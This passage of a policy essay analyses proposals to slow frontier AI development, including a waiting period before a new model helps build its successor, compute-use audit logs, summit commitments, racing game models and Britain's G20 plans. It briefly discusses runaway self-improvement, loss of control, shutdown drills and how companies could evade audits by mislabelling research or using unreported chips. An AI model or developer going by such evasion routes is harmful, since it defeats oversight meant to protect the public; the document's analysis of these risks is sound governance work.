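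The speed limit, the newest part, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one. Suppose a company finishes model B on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers would keep working with the older model A until 30 April. The rule would not stop the company from continuing its research or selling B to customers.

How much the wait slows progress depends on how much better B is than A. If B makes research 25% faster than A does, 60 days of work with A achieve what would take 48 with B, so the company loses 12 days. If B doubles the speed of research, the company loses 30. The wait therefore slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is when a runaway process would be most dangerous. It also gives evaluators two months to examine a model before that model helps design its successor.

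Even so, the total delay may be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that it postponed superintelligence by about four months, because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The four-month figure depends on the assumptions in one forecast, but the reason given for the short delay is sound.

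Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 37 days for it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate a takeoff in self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Even if every day of waiting counted in full, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks.

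Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees the plan is a step forward but doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to control superintelligence. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants American developers to pause as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This would test whether a deal is possible, but it would use up part of the American lead. Lifland thinks that lead is far shorter than the many years a safe slowdown requires.

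On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit. They called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The pace of development would then depend on that evidence rather than on fixed dates. But someone would have to define the thresholds, which governments have failed to do since Seoul.

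### Checking that a company has slowed down

A limit on training compute would not catch a company that broke the waiting rule, because the rule forbids using a model for a particular purpose. An engineer who asks the model to improve some training code looks much like one who asks it to fix a website.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest measuring how a company uses its chips. The company would log every job with its purpose, the model and data involved, and the hours of chip time. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see the totals. In their example, a company that is not pacing itself uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable. Under a pacing rule, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

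This is commercially attractive because chips that no longer do research can earn money. But a company could label research as customer service or move it to unreported chips. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. They also think the logs could help enforce a waiting period, since each entry records which model did the work.

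Auditors would also need a common definition of research that increases capabilities, or each company will choose a definition that suits it. Work on making a model more reliable, for example, could count as safety research or as product improvement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use could not absorb them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

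The argument about fixed costs is correct but incomplete. A ten-person company cannot house a team of evaluators, but Congress could exempt it by setting a computing threshold. A business that adapts a model on 16 H100s for a day uses about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little to require monitoring even under the MIRI draft. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, because a start-up whose model does not advance the frontier would never have to wait.

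Safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. An exemption based on computing power would cover some of these models. Congress could add a test for particular abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and have a public institute run it so that the developer does not pay.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as did the executives who addressed the Security Council. That is a reason for someone else to write the standards, but so far nobody has. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

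| Question | Red lines call | MIRI draft treaty | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Governments, and through them AI developers | Member states and everyone under their jurisdiction | Frontier AI companies under US law |
| To do what? | Respect bans that governments have yet to choose | Train no model above 10²⁴ FLOP; register chips; stop some research | Assess risks, admit evaluators, wait before using a new model to build the next |
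| What triggers it? | A prohibited use or behaviour | Fixed amounts of computation and chips | A new frontier model |
| By when? | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Chips registered within 120 days of entry into force | A wait of 60 to 90 days; no date for the law |
| Who checks? | An independent organisation, still to be created | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Auditors and evaluators inside the companies |
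| What follows a breach? | "Robust" enforcement, not yet defined | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the work | The government could block training or release |

### What China would have to accept

A slowdown that applied only to American companies would help Chinese companies catch up. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips, but these two aims conflict. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use the "threat of throttling", or slowing China down, to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also deepen China's suspicion of safety limits.

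The MIRI draft treats the two countries more equally, because both would stop at the same limit. American companies could keep running their existing models, which are better, but could no longer extend their lead. That might make the treaty more attractive in Beijing than in Washington, where President Trump wants to keep that lead.

American and Chinese specialists have begun to work together on verification. On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and British researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which sets out three approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Two years earlier, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification system, and for tamper-proof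 hardware that protects secrets. American and Chinese engineers could build such a device together and then compete to break it before either government agrees to any limits.

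## Why the texts stay weak: comparing the cases

Governments and companies have made nine main promises about advanced AI since 2023. None includes a penalty, and only two set a deadline. Some proposals from outside the summits have exact triggers and real consequences, but no government has adopted them. The summit texts stay weak mainly because signatories expect rivals to gain from any restraint they accept, and only slightly because of careless drafting.

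| Promise or proposal | Whom does it bind? | To do what? | What triggers it? | By when? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Ten governments and the EU | See that outsiders test models; share results where appropriate | A frontier model, undefined | Before and after release | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework; stop if risk stays above the limit | Each company's own thresholds | February 2025, for the framework only | Nobody | Nothing |
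| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Share knowledge about AI and work | Nothing | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Take note of voluntary principles | Nothing | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| New Delhi company promise, 2026 | At least 11 companies | Publish usage statistics | Nothing | June 2027 | Nobody | Nothing |
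| September call, 2026 | Nobody; 32 states make requests | Test models; explore a new institution | Thresholds yet to be defined | No date | Possibly the institution | Nothing |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | Warn each other | A "serious" incident, undefined | No fixed time | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Set up controls and audits | Nothing | No date | Auditors who work with the companies | Nothing |
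| Paris Call, 2026 | At least nine countries and nine companies | Publish test findings; be able to shut models down | Mostly nothing | No date | National authorities, if they have a standard | Nothing |
| Proposal: Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Agree on common safety measures | Nothing | November 2027 | Still to be designed | Nothing |
| Proposal: red lines call | Governments and, through them, developers | Respect bans yet to be chosen | A banned use or behaviour | End of 2026 | A new organisation | "Robust" enforcement, undefined |
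| Proposal: MIRI draft treaty | Member states | Train no model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Fixed amounts of computation | 120 days to register chips | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Proposal: Amodei's plan | Frontier companies under US law | Admit evaluators; wait before using a new model to build the next | A new frontier model | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Evaluators inside the companies | The government blocks training or release |

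Signatories have promised to assess, share, publish, explore and take note, but they have rarely said what event would require them to act. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments came closest to doing so, but each wrote its own thresholds.

Companies made both of the promises that have a date, and the dates apply only to publishing something. The Seoul deadline shows that a date alone achieves little, since several signatories missed it and nobody was responsible for asking them why.

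The promises differ most in how much they require and how many signed them. The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers and requires the least. The Paris Call is firmer but has far fewer signatories. The MIRI draft, the strictest of all, has no members.

### Wide agreements and deep ones

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes its members behave very differently than they would have without it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of the agreements they sign because many of them require little that governments would not have done anyway. A deeper agreement needs stronger enforcement because its members have more to gain by cheating.

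The Seoul commitments fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so promising to publish one required little change from them. Keeping the promise to stop would require much more, and several companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

*The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, is more hopeful. It argues that states usually break agreements because the wording is unclear or because they lack the money and staff to comply, so clearer texts, practical help and open reporting work better than punishment. This fits the testing institutes well. When Singapore and the United States got different scores from the same model, they exchanged code and closed the gap without any threat. The argument fits Anthropic's retreat less well, because the clause on stopping was clear and the company cited competition among its reasons.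 A promise to hold back a valuable model therefore probably needs a penalty behind it, even though a common test format does not.

Stricter agreements usually attract fewer members, because a text that needs everyone's consent can require no more than the least willing signatory accepts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known exception. About two dozen countries signed it at first and agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Members also stopped trading those chemicals with outsiders, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries received ten extra years and, later, money from a common fund. Every UN member has since joined, and the cuts became much deeper.

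AI resembles the ozone case in one useful way, since a few companies make most of the product. But the largest chemical makers soon had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that holds back its best model has only a weaker one to offer.

The extra years for poorer countries suggest another way around the problem. Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises when all members must accept the same rule. An AI text could give members different duties. The United States and China would test and hold back models, while Kenya and Moldova would report incidents and keep untested models out of public contracts.

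### The race in numbers

Landemore and Tang's stag hunt comparison assumes that each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A small game with invented numbers shows how this assumption depends on the risk of catastrophe.

Two countries each choose whether to wait for safety work or to race ahead. If both wait, each gets 60. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both race, each gets 50. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0.

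Suppose first that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. If the rival waits, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, compared with 60 for waiting. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 and waiting only 0.8 × 10 = 8. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 35 each, although each would have got 60 if both had waited.

If the risks rise to 50% and 60%, racing against a rival that waits is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, less than the 60 from waiting. But if the rival races, racing is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 and waiting only 0.5 × 10 = 5.

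| Average payoff to one country | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk: wait | 60 | 8 |
| Lower risk: race | 80 | 35 |
| Higher risk: wait | 60 | 5 |
| Higher risk: race | 50 | 20 |

At the higher risk, the best choice depends on how much a country trusts its rival to wait. If *q* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 60*q* + 5(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 50*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Waiting is better when 10*q* > 15(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.6. A country that is 80% sure its rival will wait can expect 49 from waiting and 44 from racing. At 50%, it can expect 32.5 from waiting and 35 from racing.

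Inspectors would therefore change nothing at the lower risk, because even a country certain that its rival was waiting would gain 20 by racing. At the higher risk, inspectors could decide the outcome by raising each side's confidence that the other is waiting from 50% to 80%. Racing alone is worth exactly as much as waiting together when the risk is 40%, so verification can support restraint only if governments believe the risk is higher than that.

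Both governments have to accept the higher figures. If one accepts them and the other accepts the lower ones, the second will race whatever the first does. The first can foresee this, so it compares 20 with 5 and races too. Evidence trusted by both governments, such as a report by scientists from both countries, could therefore matter a great deal even though it binds nobody.

A penalty can change the choice without changing anyone's view of the danger. At the lower risk, a penalty of more than 27 for racing would make waiting better whatever the rival did, since racing against a racer would then be worth less than the 8 from waiting. But the United States and China are almost the only ones who could impose such a penalty on each other.

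Drafters can also protect a country from waiting alone by making a promise take effect only once enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries to ratify it, including rich countries responsible for 55% of all rich countries' 1990 emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The treaty banning all nuclear tests shows the danger of too strict a condition. It requires 44 named countries to ratify and is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

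### When safety is a matter of degree

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

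The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a safe AI built by someone else as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would do so, because a nearly 20% chance of a good outcome is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win, and the risk would fall to 40%.

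Doubling the lead to 0.6 would reduce the risk by the same amount. This is the best safety argument for export controls on chips, but the controls may also increase enmity. If they double both the lead and enmity, the risk does not change.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's skill. Information about the rival can help in the two-country game, but there inspectors check whether the rival is waiting, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model learn how close the rival is to winning. A summit text could treat these two kinds of information differently. For example, an institute could confirm that a company completed its tests but withhold the scores from rival governments, though the public would then learn less about what the model can do.

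Both models treat the race as a single event, but governments meet repeatedly and can respond to a broken promise, which makes a series of small steps safer than one large one. The two-country game also treats each country as a single player, although American companies race one another and might continue even if China stopped.

Above all, anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the payoffs, and nobody knows whether the real risk is nearer 20% or 50%. Britain's AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that this remained highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the exchange in which Burnham read this to a parliamentary committee. The institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times,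 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Even specialists who test the models cannot settle how great the danger is, so governments can disagree about it without ignoring the evidence.

Misuse is easier to count than loss of control. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such figures may persuade a sceptical government faster than a forecast can. But they are not evidence of loss of control, and a government could respond by improving its defences while still racing to develop advanced AI.

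### Sovereignty, profit and open weights

Some governments object to creating new international institutions rather than to the rules themselves. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September that the United States would press other G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement Pillars*, the ministers who met in North Carolina that week wanted each country to set its own rules for new technology and "preserve national sovereignty", though they allowed for international discussions.

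This objection rules out a global inspector, but not a common rule that each country applies itself, like the minimum tax on companies. Governments also change their minds about what sovereignty requires. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, citing its "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. Less than two years later, it was on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories.

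Governments, like companies, have commercial interests, and a host that wants to attract investors has a reason not to present them with a list of duties. At the 2025 Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city, away from the main event.

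Companies want to control what outsiders reveal. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee that questioned Burnham, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but an evaluator cannot fully reassure the public or a rival government if the developer decides what they may read.

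Open-weight models limit what any agreement among leading developers can achieve. If anyone can download a similar model a year later, holding back the first one gains at most a year for improving defences. Likely signatories also disagree about open weights. Burnham wants developers to keep models in the hands of "good actors", while China promotes open-source models. Drafters could avoid some of this disagreement by restricting only models that cross a threshold for hacking or biological weapons, which would leave most open-weight releases unrestricted.

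### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit in the series takes place at Palexpo in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can hold preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva".

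Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, is coordinating the summit preparations. The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the work, with the foreign and economic ministries. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome (Federal Council, 2026). It wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. This leaves open whether countries will negotiate a text.

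Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the work, wants developing countries to take part and AI governance to be "operational", as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, asks for more in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026). He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, common standards and independent testing. Members from every parliamentary group have backed a motion asking for that ambition and the money to support it, and the government has recommended accepting the motion.

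Andrey draws a useful comparison with Basel, where central banks and regulators have negotiated banking standards since the 1970s. Those standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules, so governments that reject a global regulator can still take part.

The Geneva summit is well suited to promises that companies and many countries can carry out without giving up a competitive lead. The usage statistics promised in New Delhi are due there, so the Swiss could publish which companies delivered them and ask for quarterly figures in common job categories. They could also list the Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework. Testing institutes could bring a single format for reporting results, including the prompts and settings they used, and countries without an institute could agree to accept findings from two institutes elsewhere. Two days are too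 short to draft these details, but the preparatory events could settle them by spring.

A promise to hold back a model is less suited to the Geneva summit because many participants have no frontier developer to restrain, and the few that matter most would have to agree in advance. If the summit produces only a general declaration, the next opportunity for a stronger commitment will be the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates (Swissinfo, 2026).

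### Britain's G20 year

The G20 includes the main countries missing from the September call at its launch, including the United States and China. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in mid-December. In September, hours after Trump had rejected limits, Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

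On 30 November, he named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and set out four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the government will announce its full G20 priorities only after that summit.

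The guardrails are still principles, without triggers or deadlines. Clauses from the earlier cases could make each of them more precise:

| Guardrail | A clause that could fit |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Developers hold regular shutdown drills and publish how long each took |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A company reports within 24 hours if its agent enters an outside system |
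| Independent experts check that developers manage the risks | Institutes in two countries get 20 working days with a model before release |
| AI is a force for good, kept from bad actors | Before publishing a model's weights, developers test how easily users can remove its safeguards |

The reporting clause has the best chance. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours and toughen fines for those that cut corners, so the government would be asking others to do what it plans to do itself. The G20 also has a suitable body in the Financial Stability Board, whose chair called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported. Using the board to share alerts about attacks on banks would not require the new institution that Washington opposes.

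Testing before release will be harder to agree on because the White House wanted American officials to see new models first. The draft may have to give those officials a short head start.

Britain's position is weaker because it has no dedicated AI law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking an international deal before introducing one, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting may avoid rules that conflict with a later agreement. But if every country waits for the others to agree first, US opposition can delay national laws as well. A British testing law would give negotiators a working example and show that Britain accepts the duties it proposes.

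The G20 cannot compel its members, and it adopts texts by consensus, so a single refusal can weaken or block a clause. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Britain could prepare for a refusal by drafting two texts, as it did at Bletchley. All G20 members would sign the first, on alerts and common definitions, while willing countries and companies would sign the second, on testing and delayed release. The second text's strictest duties would take effect only once both American and Chinese developers had joined, so that no signatory would have to delay a release alone.
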